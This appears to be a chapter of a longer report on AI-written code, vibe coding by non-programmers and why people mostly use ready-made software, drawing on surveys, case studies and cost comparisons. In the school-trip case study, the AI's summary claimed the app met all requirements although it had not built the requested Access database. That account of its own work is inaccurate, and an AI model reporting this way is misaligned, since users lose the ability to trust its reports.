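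*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the mid-sized company where AI wrote about 90 percent of pull requests. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The target was a kind of forecast, and it proved about right, since the company came close to double in the tenth month. Each engineer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept growing with practice. The new pull requests were larger than before, so engineers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces.

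Checking the code became the bottleneck. Reviewers each handled twice as many pull requests, increasingly approved them without comment, and left much of the checking to automatic tools. The share of changes the company later had to undo stayed flat. He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case because it paid for unlimited AI use, yet gains in its older code were close to zero.

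Workers' own estimates remain higher than most measurements. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work instead, respondents gave lower estimates, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. The estimates can differ because AI also speeds up work of little value, such as building an attractive but unnecessary dashboard in an hour instead of a week.

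The tools have kept improving. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains an AI model. Those using Anthropic's newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, achieved in eight. The study compared two AI models, so it does not show how long the job would take without AI. But a 1.8-fold speedup between models less than a year apart is a good reason not to apply a result from early 2025 to the end of 2026.

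### Has AI reached the essential difficulty?

People who doubt that AI will change software much often borrow Brooks's distinction to argue that AI removes only the accidental difficulty of writing code. Amodei accepted part of this in March 2025, when he said programmers would still have to specify the application, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure. The small gains in old code at He's company also fit the argument, if the hard part there is knowing why the code is the way it is.

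This described Copilot well in 2021, but the agents of 2026 do more. Anthropic reports that after a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the incident and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken a person two to three days. The main difficulty was finding out what was wrong, which nobody had specified.

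Anthropic gave AI agents an open research question about whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, though the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People had chosen the question and how to score the answers.

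Evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what to do next. A Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. All these examples come from Anthropic, which sells Claude and chose which successes to describe, though it also published the less favourable 20 percent figure.

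Brooks's essential difficulty includes finding the questions and answering them, and AI has made more progress on finding them. In the salary report, an agent could notice that one employee moved from Sales to Support in June, explain the three ways to count her pay, and look up which one the tax office requires. It could also suggest a version for the sales manager. But if the manager wants the figures to show how well her team did, only she can decide whether the employee still counted as part of it. AI can make that decision easier to see and quicker to carry out, so the share of work that tools cannot help with is smaller than it was in 1986.

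### What happened to programmers' jobs

None of the five forecasts gave a date for the end of the occupation. Amodei came closest at Davos in January 2026, when he said, "I think… I don't know… we might be six to twelve months away" (quoted in Rahul M, 2026, *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do*). Fortune (2026) left out his hedges and wrote that engineers were six to twelve months from being "obsolete". IBTimes UK went further with its headline, *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year*.

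The deadline is January 20, 2027, so the forecast is still open. "All" looks very unlikely, because in June Anthropic's own engineers were still choosing goals and reviewing results. "Most" is easier to defend for code than for the whole job "end to end". Even if the forecast came true in full, that alone would not end the occupation. Herbert Simon argued in 1960 that people can keep work that machines are able to do if the machines have a larger advantage elsewhere. Amodei used the same principle in 2025 to argue that programmers would become more productive while some tasks remained theirs, though he expected AI to take over those tasks eventually.

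American vacancies for software developers fell sharply, but AI alone does not explain the timing. Vacancies on the job site Indeed more than doubled between early 2020 and early 2022, then fell to about a third below their early-2020 level by mid-2025. The fall began months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and was steep well before coding agents were widely used. Rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom better explain why it began.

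Employment figures can also be misleading. In 2025 newspapers reported that more than a quarter of American computer programming jobs had vanished in two years. That figure covered only "computer programmers", an official category of about 120,000 people who mainly turn other people's designs into code. The statistics count about 1.7 million "software developers" separately, and their numbers did not collapse.

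The evidence that AI has reduced programming jobs is strongest for young developers. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found in payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, with no similar fall among older developers. Beginners do more of the well-specified tasks that AI could do first. But companies that have hired too many people also tend to stop recruiting beginners before they dismiss experienced staff, so AI may explain only part of the decline.

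These employment figures end before AI wrote most of the code at Google or Anthropic. The occupation still existed in 2026, when Microsoft alone had tens of thousands of engineers, but it could shrink without mass layoffs. For example, the e-commerce company Shopify now requires teams to show why AI cannot do a job before asking to hire someone.

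## Software made by non-programmers with AI, 2025–2026

People who cannot program can also use the AI tools that write code for programmers. This gives the prediction that users will make their own software its best chance of coming true since the spreadsheet.

### Karpathy's weekend projects

Making software this way is usually called vibe coding, a name that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, introduced in a social media post in February 2025. *What really happens when a dev vibes with the code?* quotes his description of "a new kind of coding" in which "you fully give in to the vibes" and "forget that the code even exists". He accepted the AI's changes without reading them and pasted any error messages back to it. He thought this was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects.

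Karpathy is an expert programmer who was choosing not to read the code. If a project went wrong, he could start reading it, an option that a non-programmer doesn't have.

The term "vibe coding" soon spread beyond weekend projects, and Collins Dictionary made it Word of the Year for 2025. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 academic papers, articles and blog posts. Of the 239 that helped to define vibe coding, only 33 described it as development by end users or non-programmers. Many of the others used the term for professional work with AI, sometimes with careful checking. A growing literature on vibe coding is therefore weak evidence that non-programmers are making software.

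Some people make that larger claim. Replit, which sells an online tool for building applications, has told customers that they no longer need to "learn programming languages and syntax". *From code to care in hours*, an article about hospitals, says the era when a department needed a budget, developers and time to get an AI tool "has ended". In *Vibe coding, one year later*, subtitled "I may never buy an app again", Scheinfeldt (2026) writes that we are approaching the point where "we can all have bespoke software" by telling AI what we want.

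None of these statements has a deadline or a number, and all are mainly about capability. They resemble Peter Elias's 1961 idea of instructing computers in natural language.

### From a request to a working swim log

Tom Scheinfeldt, who works in digital humanities, used to record his swimming with an app called Commit Swimming. He typed each workout in plain text, and the app turned it into data. An app like this can read "4 x 100 free, 8 x 50 back" as 400 yards of freestyle and 400 of backstroke. Then its developers began withdrawing the version for individuals to concentrate on a product for swimming teams. Scheinfeldt found nothing else in the App Store that could read plain text. He used inferior apps for a while, then described what he wanted to Claude.

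Scheinfeldt himself had to create folders on his computer for the files, a repository on GitHub to keep the code and its earlier versions, and containers on Railway, a company that runs other people's software on its servers. (A container is a package holding a program and whatever it needs to run.) Claude did the rest, and Scheinfeldt never looked at the code. The new app, Swim Log, does nearly everything the old one did, and also records gym workouts, estimates calories and plans future sessions. When he wants something changed, he asks Claude.

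Nobody sells Swim Log, but it costs money to run because Railway charges for hosting and Anthropic charges regular users of Claude. Scheinfeldt has also taken over the developer's responsibilities. If a fault deleted a year of workouts, he would have no company to complain to, though he could ask Claude to help recover them.

He then made Recipe Box in October 2026 and Capture in November. Capture replaced his notes app and the paper journal where he kept his to-do list. He had tried eight ready-made notes apps, and each did too much or too little.

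Scheinfeldt had more experience with software than a typical non-programmer. He had worked on software projects for years, and about a year earlier he had used Claude to build AcadiMeet, a scheduling app for academics. Someone who has never heard of a repository might have given up during the preparations. AI application builders such as Lovable and Replit remove most of this work by putting the chat, the database and the hosting on one website.

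He made AcadiMeet for other people but designed it around his own preferences, because working with Claude let him skip the usual stage of listening to users. "AI centers attention on you," he writes. That does no harm when the maker is the only user, and he now plans to make apps only for himself and for people whose needs he knows equally well.

### Seven minutes to build, a day to test

Cristina Mancas teaches primary school in Bucharest and had no experience developing software. When she needed an application, Christian Mancas, a computer scientist, made it for her. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how she made one herself.

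She wanted to manage school trips, and wrote a long description in Romanian for Google AI Studio. It included rules that any teacher would know, such as that a class has between 10 and 27 pupils and that only pupils from the class going on a trip can sign up for it. She also asked for a list of pupils who had not paid by the day before the trip. About seven minutes later she had a working application in excellent Romanian, filled with invented pupils and real Romanian schools. Publishing it online took three more minutes.

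The two of them spent more than 24 hours on testing. The list of pupils who owed money included everyone on the trip, although an unrequested column marked who had paid. The list also left out dates of birth, so a teacher could not tell apart two pupils with the same name. The AI wrote in its summary that the application "was built according to all the specified requirements", although Mancas had asked for a Microsoft Access database and got a website that looked like one. The site offered an Access file that it could not supply.

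For comparison, Christian Mancas built an Access version by hand in about four hours. The AI was far faster, but testing its version took about 200 times as long as generating it. A busy teacher would probably test much less than two people writing a research paper, and would find some faults only while organising a real trip.

The paper says it proves that "almost anybody can successfully vibe code", but one case cannot prove that. Cristina Mancas was a skilled user of Access applications and had just completed a Google course on AI. Her colleague added four technical requirements to her description. One was to enforce the links between tables, so that a trip could not refer to a class that did not exist. Still, she wrote most of the description herself, and it was good enough for the AI to produce most of what she wanted. Fred Brooks would have called the rules about classes and payments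 the essential part of the job, and she knew them better than a programmer would have.

### Who does well at vibe coding

In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) tested 100 university students in Zurich. Each student had to copy a sample application, add features to another, and build one so unusual that they had to describe it feature by feature. The students typed requests to an AI model and tried out the results, but could not see the code. One of the researchers graded the applications without knowing who had made them. The students also wrote an essay and took tests in computer science and general reasoning.

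The average score for the three tasks was 45 out of 100, and the best student got 83. The table shows how closely the other tests predicted these scores. A correlation of 0 means that a test doesn't help predict the score, and 1 means that it predicts the score perfectly.

| Test | Correlation with vibe-coding score | After allowing for general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.39 | 0.28 |
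| General reasoning | 0.35 | – |
| Writing | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Knowledge of computer science helped even though nobody could see the code. Perhaps students who had learned more programming were better at saying what should happen in unusual cases. Writing skill was also linked to higher scores, but once the researchers controlled for general reasoning, the remaining link could have been due to chance. Computer science and writing together accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in scores. Students who used AI most often scored somewhat lower, which surprised the researchers.

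All 100 students had completed an introductory computer science course and had used AI for programming before, so the study cannot show how complete beginners would do. The study used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. Students would very likely score higher with the models of late 2026, but it is harder to guess whether computer science would still give them an advantage.

Experience also affects what people do with the code. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) reports a survey of 162 people who vibe code, divided equally between non-developers, novices and professionals. The three groups had similar opinions of the code, and all knew it could be faulty. But about 45 percent of the professionals said they always checked it before use, while the only people who said they never checked it were non-developers. Less experienced people were also more likely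 to ask the AI to try again than to look for the fault themselves.

These are people's own accounts, and the groups are less distinct than they look, because 25 of the 96 people whose answers the researchers could compare had described their programming experience differently four weeks earlier. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it resembles Raymond Panko's finding that people who build spreadsheets seldom test them systematically. Non-programmers can check a tool without reading its code by trying cases where they already know the answer, but they have to think of doing so.

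### Small tools in hospitals

Hospitals have many problems that are too specialised to interest a software company. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of patients who need regular injections in the eye, usually every 4 to 16 weeks. To plan the next injection, the doctor has to work out how long ago the last one was, and often does this by counting weeks on a calendar. One clinician described to an AI tool a web page with two date boxes, the second already set to today, which would show the interval in weeks and days. The page was ready in less than fifteen minutes and saves about 30 seconds per patient, so after about 30 patients it had saved as much time as it took to make.

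A second tool, the Cataract Calendar, prints a schedule of eye drops for patients recovering from surgery. The idea won a competition at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Its makers built a prototype with Lovable and still have to test whether it helps patients take their drops correctly. A mistake in the tool could harm a patient who had no part in making it.

Ong and colleagues therefore propose three levels of checking. A clinician working alone can test a personal tool if it uses no patient data and does not affect clinical decisions. If a department shares a tool, a second person should review its logic and a named person should maintain it. A tool that patients use, or that influences their treatment, needs formal hospital approval, preferably with help from professional developers. A personal tool can move up a level when a colleague starts using it, even if its code has not changed.

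The two tools were made by early enthusiasts of vibe coding, so they don't show how many clinicians tried it and failed. Another hospital team made an application to track the radioactive seeds used in some cancer treatments (Wang, Aramburu Núñez and colleagues, *AI-assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management*). Colleagues with minimal coding experience could modify it independently. That is encouraging, because tools that only their maker can change tend to fall out of use when the maker leaves, but this is one institution's experience. *From code to care in hours* is roughly right about the date calculator but wrong about the Cataract Calendar, which still needs time and expert help before patients can rely on it.

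### Wrong answers and exposed data

In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) looked for programs that gave wrong answers about safety on building sites but ran normally, so users had no sign of a fault. He had an AI model write 150 requests in the style of safety managers, foremen and construction workers. In one, a foreman who said he was "slammed" wanted a quick app to tell him whether a 15-foot trench needed a shield.

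Three AI models answered every request, which produced 450 programs. About 85 percent of them, or roughly 380, ran, but about 45 percent of those that ran got the safety logic wrong without any warning. Only about 210 programs ran and got the safety logic right.

The test was harsh because the imaginary workers left out necessary measurements on purpose and no model could correct its first attempt. Uddin also used small models such as GPT-4o-Mini, which were far behind the best models of late 2026, so his error rate is a poor guide to current tools. The kind of failure he found is still worth worrying about, because a foreman who cannot read code sees a confident answer and cannot check the code behind it.

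Security flaws are even harder for users to notice, because a tool can give the right answer every time and still be unsafe. A school-trip application could show a teacher correct lists while letting any stranger download the pupils' names and birthdays. In 2025 employees of Replit scanned 1,645 applications made with Lovable, a competitor, and found that 170 exposed information about their users. The usual cause was a missing or faulty database rule about who may read which records. Normal use would not have revealed the problem, because users see only what the screen shows.

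*The VIBE-HI framework*, a proposal for evaluating vibe-coded software in healthcare, cites research that found exploitable weaknesses in more than 40 percent of AI-generated code. Such figures depend heavily on which tasks the researchers chose. In a 2021 test of Copilot, Hammond Pearce and colleagues found weaknesses in about 40 percent of 1,689 programs, but they deliberately chose tasks where security mistakes were likely, so their result doesn't mean that attackers could break into 40 percent of the applications people make with AI. The Lovable scan, which found problems in about 10 percent of the applications it checked, examined software closer to what a non-programmer would produce, but it covered one platform at one time and came from a rival.

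*The VIBE-HI framework* also reports that AI models recommend software packages that don't exist, at rates approaching 20 percent. An attacker who learns which names the models tend to invent can publish a harmful package under one of them. A non-programmer would probably let the AI install it without noticing the unfamiliar name, which a programmer might catch.

### How many people have done it

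By late 2026 it was clear that some people with little or no programming training could get a small working program by describing it to an AI. The number who had done so is much less certain, and the most impressive figures come from companies that sell AI coding tools.

Thorgeirsson and colleagues collected several of these numbers. Replit reports more than 40 million users, and its chief executive has said that 75 percent of them never write a line of code. But Replit was popular in schools years before it offered AI, and a person who never writes code may also never have finished an application. Lovable says its users have created more than 10 million projects, but a project can be an abandoned first attempt, and one person can start many. If the average user started five projects and one user in ten kept a tool they made, 10 million projects would mean 200,000 people with a lasting tool.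 Both assumptions are invented, but they are consistent with Lovable's total.

The number of new apps in the Apple and Google stores is no better as a measure. A rise in submissions does not show whether programmers made the apps, and someone who makes a tool for private use and runs it as a website never has to submit it to a store.

Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications, reported that about a third of people who build tools with AI at work have no formal programming background (Gillespie, 2026, *34% of people shipping software using AI tools have no formal programming*). The survey covered 818 American workers and included only those who had built or deployed a working tool with AI in the past year, so it cannot show how common such people are. Those without a formal background would be about 1 percent of all workers if 3 percent of workers had built something, and about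 10 percent if 30 percent had.

Zapier also defined "formal" narrowly, so self-taught programmers who had never studied programming at college or worked as developers counted as having no formal background. And 71 percent of this group used AI assistants inside programming tools, which is surprisingly high for people who can't program. These details get lost when others repeat the figure. KRDO, an American local news site, reposted the same article under the title *34% of people shipping software using AI tools have no formal programming*.

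YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 American adults in April, found that 11 percent had used AI to "assist in coding". This was the least common of the 23 uses listed, and 52 percent said they would not consider it. The 11 percent includes professional programmers and students doing homework, but the question may miss people who had an AI make a tool for them, as may Eurostat's question about writing code. YouGov also drew its respondents from a panel of survey volunteers, though it weighted the answers to match the population.

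A probability survey, which selects people at random, would be better. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports one by the Pew Research Center, which questioned 5,119 American adults in February. Pew asked whether people used chatbots for medical advice, news, companionship and several other purposes, but the published questions did not include making software. There seems to be no probability survey that gives the share of adults who have made software with AI.

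Pew found that 51 percent of American adults did not use AI chatbots in February 2026. A few of them may have used a specialised application builder, but it is very unlikely that most American adults had made software with AI by then. The share who had made a tool for their own use was probably far below half, since only 11 percent told YouGov they had used AI even to help with coding.

### Trying, keeping and replacing

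These surveys would count someone who made a quiz for a birthday party and never opened it again. The prediction that people will make their own software means more if they keep using what they make, and more still if it replaces something they would otherwise have bought.

In Zapier's survey, 54 percent of the builders with no formal background, or about 150 people, said that most or all of their tools were still in use. The survey covered workers who had built something in the previous twelve months, so some of the tools may have been only a few weeks old. It also excluded people who had tried to make a tool and failed, so the figure is higher than it would be for everyone who tries.

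Research on longer use is scarce. Siddeeq and colleagues found 105 sources that reported on short-term productivity and only 8 that reported on long-term productivity. Most of the comparable studies found short-term gains, but 15 of 19 comparable findings on long-term maintainability were negative. Many of these studies covered professional developers or the AI tools themselves, so the results may not apply to a small personal tool, such as a recipe collection with one user. A small tool also needs less maintenance, and its owner can sometimes ask an AI to rebuild it from scratch.

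Evidence that people have replaced ready-made products comes mostly from individual accounts such as Scheinfeldt's. Of his three apps, Capture is the clearest replacement, because he gave up a notes app he could have kept using. Swim Log replaced a product that was disappearing anyway, and Recipe Box holds recipes he used to keep in a notes app. He had been using Capture for less than a month when he wrote about it on November 23, 2026.

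## Why people who could make software mostly use ready-made software

Scheinfeldt tried eight ready-made notes apps before he asked Claude to make Capture. Many people would have settled for one of the eight. Ready-made software costs money and seldom fits perfectly, but for most of the history of computing, those drawbacks were easier to accept than the time it took to make your own.

### Three years with a small tool

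Suppose someone wants a log of household repairs and values an hour of their time at $25. A ready-made app costs $30 a year. Writing a similar tool by hand takes 20 hours, plus 5 hours of upkeep a year. Making it with AI takes 2 hours, plus 1 hour a year. These figures are only illustrative. The cost over three years is

$25 × (hours to build + 3 × yearly hours of upkeep) + 3 × yearly fees

| | Building | Upkeep | Fees | Total | What a better fit must be worth |
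|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made | – | – | $90 | $90 | – |
| Written by hand | $500 | $375 | – | $875 | $262 a year |
| Made with AI | $50 | $75 | – | $125 | $12 a year |

The last column is the extra cost over the ready-made app, divided by three. The handwritten tool would have to save its owner about 12 minutes a week to be worth $262 a year, while the AI-made tool would have to save only 28 minutes a year.

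Upkeep is 43 percent of the cost of the handwritten tool and 60 percent of the cost of the AI-made one. If AI halved the building time again, the owner would save only $25. If the AI-made tool needed five hours of upkeep a year, its total cost would rise to $425. AI can do much of the repair work too, but the owner still has to notice the problem, describe it and check the result.

The AI figure leaves out any subscription, which at $20 a month would add $720 over three years and make the AI-made tool almost as expensive as the handwritten one. Someone who makes ten tools can spread that cost across them, and someone who already pays for AI for other reasons can ignore it. But many ready-made apps are free, and even without a subscription, the AI-made tool has to be worth about $42 a year more than a free app to justify making it.

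The same calculation helps explain why people adopted spreadsheets. A household budget that takes half an hour to set up and half an hour a year to maintain costs $50 over three years, if the user already has the spreadsheet program.

The table also leaves out the risk that the tool won't work. Blackwell's *First Steps in Programming* treats programming as an investment of attention that may be wasted. In his example, a user can correct a misspelling that occurs throughout a document by hand, which is dull but safe, or use search and replace, which is quicker but can go wrong. Replacing every "form" with "from", for instance, also turns "information" into "infromation". In Blackwell's simulation, the user first looks at the document to estimate the work involved, and may reasonably correct a short one by hand.

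Blackwell simulated only this small task, but his account explains why the same person might automate one job and refuse to automate another. It also shows that the table should include failed attempts. If half of all attempts with AI fail after two hours, each working tool costs an extra $50 on average, and the better fit must be worth $28 a year instead of $12.

### Why people do not stop to find a better way

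In 1987 John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson, researchers at IBM, described the "paradox of the active user". People would save time in the long run if they learned a system properly, but they skip the manual because they want to finish a task such as writing a letter. They also rely on what they already know, which helps them start but can mislead them. A typist who thinks of a word processor as a typewriter may press the space bar to move along a line and be surprised when the words shift. Once people find a method that works, they tend to keep it, even if the menus offer a better one.

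Carroll and Rosson treated these habits as part of how people learn, rather than as faults that a better manual would fix. Making a tool requires even more patience than learning one, because the work comes first and the benefit may be months away.

Mackay (1991), in *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software*, studied when people interrupt their work to change their software. She followed 51 staff members of Project Athena, a campus computing project at MIT, for four months that included a large office move and a major software upgrade. She interviewed them in their offices, went through the files that stored their changes and collected automatic records. The group ranged from secretaries to systems programmers, and 23 of them had taken at most one computer course and never worked as programmers. Mackay counted only changes that required no code, such as new menus, fonts and keyboard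 shortcuts. These were the reasons people gave most often:

| Why they customised | Share | Why they did not | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They noticed they kept repeating something | 43% | Lack of time | 63% |
| They wanted a changed system to work as before | 43% | Too hard to change | 33% |
| Something became too annoying | 41% | Not interested | 12% |
| They saw something neat | 39% | An upgrade had broken things | 12% |

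People who cited "lack of time" often meant that they did not want to risk an unknown amount of it. Mackay gives the example of someone with a report due at five o'clock. Automating part of the work might save 20 minutes, but there is no benefit to finishing early, and if the automation fails there may be no report at all. Mackay concluded that people "satisfice", Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. People were also most likely to customise a program when they were first learning it and knew least about what they would need.

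Project Athena's software was unusually easy to customise in some ways and difficult in others, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the reluctance is striking because these people had the software, permission to change it and expert colleagues nearby.

Later evidence on ordinary word processors is contradictory. Spool (2011), in *Do users change their settings?*, recalls an early experiment in which several hundred people sent him their Microsoft Word settings files. Fewer than 5 percent had changed any of the more than 150 settings. Automatic saving was off by default because a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros, which meant "off", expecting someone to give him the real values later. People told Spool they had left it off because Microsoft must have had a reason. Programmers and designers were the exception, and had often changed more than 40 percent of the settings.

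Page, Johnsgard and colleagues (1996), in *User Customization of a Word Processor*, found nearly the opposite. They collected the settings of 101 WordPerfect users after 28 days, without telling them that the study was about customisation, and 92 percent had changed something. More than a third had changed how often the program saved a backup, most of them to make it more frequent. The bar of buttons at the top of the window was easy to change, and 77 percent had altered it, while only 4 percent had altered the menus. During the 28 days, 16 percent recorded a macro, a series of actions that the program can repeat, which was the closest thing to programming that the study measured.

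The WordPerfect study deserves more weight, because Spool gives few details of his. But its participants had registered their software and agreed to take part in a month-long study, so they were probably keener than average. Page and colleagues thought their results counted against Mackay's picture of users too busy to customise, since the people who used WordPerfect most had changed it most. But heavy users also gain most from a change. A new button may save an hour a month for someone who writes all day and a few seconds for someone who writes one letter a month, so both can be satisficing even if only the first adds it.

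### What ready-made software has in its favour

Ready-made software also has advantages that do not depend on its users' habits. *Bundling Information Goods* explains that digital copies are identical to the original and cost almost nothing to make and distribute. A company that spends $3 million a year on an app with a million users needs $3 a year from each of them to cover its costs. The $3 million can pay for testers, security specialists and support staff. Someone who makes a tool alone bears the whole cost. AI has made that cost much smaller, but companies can use AI to reduce their costs too.

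People also want software that works with what other people use. A new messaging app is useless until someone else installs it, and an accountant needs files that clients can open. *Network Externalities in Microcomputer Software* (Brynjolfsson and Kemerer, 1996) estimated what this was worth to buyers of spreadsheet programs between 1987 and 1992. After allowing for differences in features, programs with the menus of Lotus 1-2-3, then the dominant product, cost 46 percent more on average, and a program with 1 percent more existing users cost about 0.75 percent more. Popular programs may also have been better in ways the study could not measure, and the exact figures changed with the products included, but buyers seem to have paid a good deal for software that other people used.

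This matters a great deal for a calendar that a whole office shares, but less for a private tool. A swimmer's training log does not have to exchange files with anyone, and AI can often write code that reads a common file format.

At work, the employer may decide what software people can use. In the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), 73 percent of businesses said they restricted administrator rights, which people often need to install a program. In the smallest size group, 64 percent of businesses allowed access only from company-owned devices. The survey did not measure how many employees had wanted to install something they had made. Spreadsheets avoided these restrictions because the employer had already installed the program and nobody had to approve a formula.

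Many people also don't know what they want built, and working that out is part of what Fred Brooks called the essential difficulty. Someone making even a simple to-do list has to decide whether, if the plants are watered two days late, the next reminder should come a week after the watering or a week after the original date. The makers of a ready-made app have usually faced this question, and their customers may never notice it. Only two of Mackay's participants (4 percent) gave not yet knowing what they needed as a reason for leaving their software alone. That probably understates the problem, since people can hardly report a need they haven't thought of.

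### The case that demand was blocked

Advocates of software that users can change reject the conclusion that people are content with what they buy. *Malleable software* (Litt, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), an essay from the research lab Ink & Switch, argues that demand has looked low because programs, operating systems and app stores make changes difficult. People rearrange their kitchens and workshops without thinking of themselves as designers, but to change software they can usually only ask the developer, who has to refuse most requests because granting them all would bloat the product.

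One of the essay's authors worked on a team that tracked its tasks with index cards on a wall. The team kept changing the layout, and at one point set aside a special area for some cards. When it moved to an online tracker to accommodate remote colleagues, the tracker could not show that area, so the team gave up that part of its process. Trying a new idea had taken minutes with the cards but could now take hours, if it was possible at all. If someone had surveyed the team a year later, nobody might have asked for the special area, though the team had once found it useful.

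Litt and colleagues want people to start with existing software and change the parts that do not suit them. They call it a waste of time for everyone to make all their own tools. Changing software should follow a "gentle slope", in which each slightly larger change requires only slightly more skill. A spreadsheet user can type a number into a colleague's sheet today, add a label next week and change a formula next month. By contrast, someone who wants more than a web browser's settings allow may have to leave the browser, learn to write an extension and package it.

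They would replace the 2 hours of building in the comparison with a few minutes of editing, and leave most of the upkeep to the original developer. AI alone does not make this possible. It can write a new notes app, but it usually cannot add a button to an existing one whose code the user cannot access. Litt and colleagues compare this to bringing a talented chef to a food court, where there is no kitchen to cook in.

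They tested the idea on themselves with Patchwork, an environment in which users can add tools to shared documents. While writing the essay, they used AI to make a tool in a few minutes that counted the words in each section, and a co-author who wanted it could install it from a link. Another tool, for tracking requests for feedback, got little use. These examples of what is possible are encouraging, but the people involved design software for a living, and Spool found that such people change their settings far more than others do. The essay also leaves open who would pay to maintain tools that anyone can alter, and how to stop a stranger's modification from stealing data.

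When a messaging app his family liked closed down, the novelist Robin Sloan made a replacement for four people. *An app can be a home-cooked meal* (Sloan, 2020) reports that it took about a week, roughly half of it spent on the certificates and permissions Apple requires before an app will run on someone's iPhone. At $25 an hour, a 40-hour week of his work would cost $1,000, about $500 of it to meet Apple's requirements.

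The app has needed very little upkeep. In the first two years he added one feature, at his mother's request. By February 2025 he had "changed literally nothing" for a year, yet the app had gone from build 26 to build 30. He distributes it through TestFlight, Apple's service for trial versions, where each build expires after 90 days, so he probably had to keep uploading the same app. The four users all know him, which also makes them easier to support than strangers.

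The cost comparison misses what Sloan considers the main benefit of his app. In *Five years of home-cooked apps* (2025), he calls it "sovereignty", meaning that the app will not acquire advertisements, AI features or a new design unless his family wants them. He also enjoyed making it, as a home cook enjoys cooking, so not all 40 hours should count against it. Both points favour self-made software, but how strongly depends on the person, and Sloan had been writing code for most of his life.

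Platform rules still make self-made software harder to use. In March 2026 Apple was holding back updates to Replit and Vibecode, two apps for making software with AI, according to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026). Apple cited a long-standing rule that, according to The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe coding apps from publishing updates*, forbids an app to download or run code that changes what it or another app does. The rule helps protect users from apps that become malicious after Apple has approved them, but it also restricts apps whose purpose is to produce new software. People could still make websites with AI and open them on an iPhone, so Apple had made self-made software less convenient without preventing it.

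### How to tell low demand from blocked demand

Low demand and difficult tools would each explain why few people make software, so counting those who do cannot settle which is responsible. Most owners of early home computers came to rely on ready-made software, even though they could program without anyone's permission. That suggests low demand, but BASIC was hard enough to put off people who might have welcomed an easier tool. Spreadsheets suggest that demand existed when the tool suited the work.

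An experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers randomly assign 3,000 office workers, whose employers have agreed to take part, to three groups of 1,000. The first group carries on as before. The second gets an AI tool for making and altering software, permission to run the results, and access to the data in the programs they already use. The third group's members describe what annoys them to a developer, who makes or changes a tool for them and maintains it. A year later, the researchers count how many people in each group use a tool made or changed to suit them every week. Suppose almost nobody in the first group does. The numbers below are invented.

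| Make their own (second group) | Have it made (third group) | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 350 | Tools and rules had blocked demand |
| 40 | 350 | People want a better fit but not the work of making it |
| 40 | 50 | Ready-made software is good enough for most people |

A fourth group with the AI tool but neither the permission nor the data would show how much the rules matter by themselves. The researchers would have to wait the full year, since many people will try a new tool in its first week.

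Nobody seems to have run an experiment like this. *Triggering Triggers and Burying Barriers to Customizing Software* notes that few researchers have formally measured what leads people to customise even existing programs. The older studies fit the middle row best. Everyone in Mackay's study had borrowed some of their customisation files from other people. In the WordPerfect study, 63 percent used macros, counting ones that came with the program or from someone else, but only 16 percent recorded one of their own that month.

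## How accurate technology forecasts have been when counted

Many predictions about programming were too optimistic about how much would change and how soon, but they cannot show how often technology forecasts in general fail. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on wide reading rather than counting, gives the common impression that futurists judge fairly well what will become technically possible but "are often too optimistic about timelines". To test that impression, researchers have to gather a large set of forecasts and check every one they can, including the dull ones.

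Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions that Americans made in those years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the subject of the prediction did not improve it. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, although they should have been more accurate if forecasters simply exaggerated change.

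### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts grade the list independently. They gave a 1 to a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 to a good one that had come true, a 3 to one that might still come true, a 4 to a plain mistake and a 5 to one that seemed absurd. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

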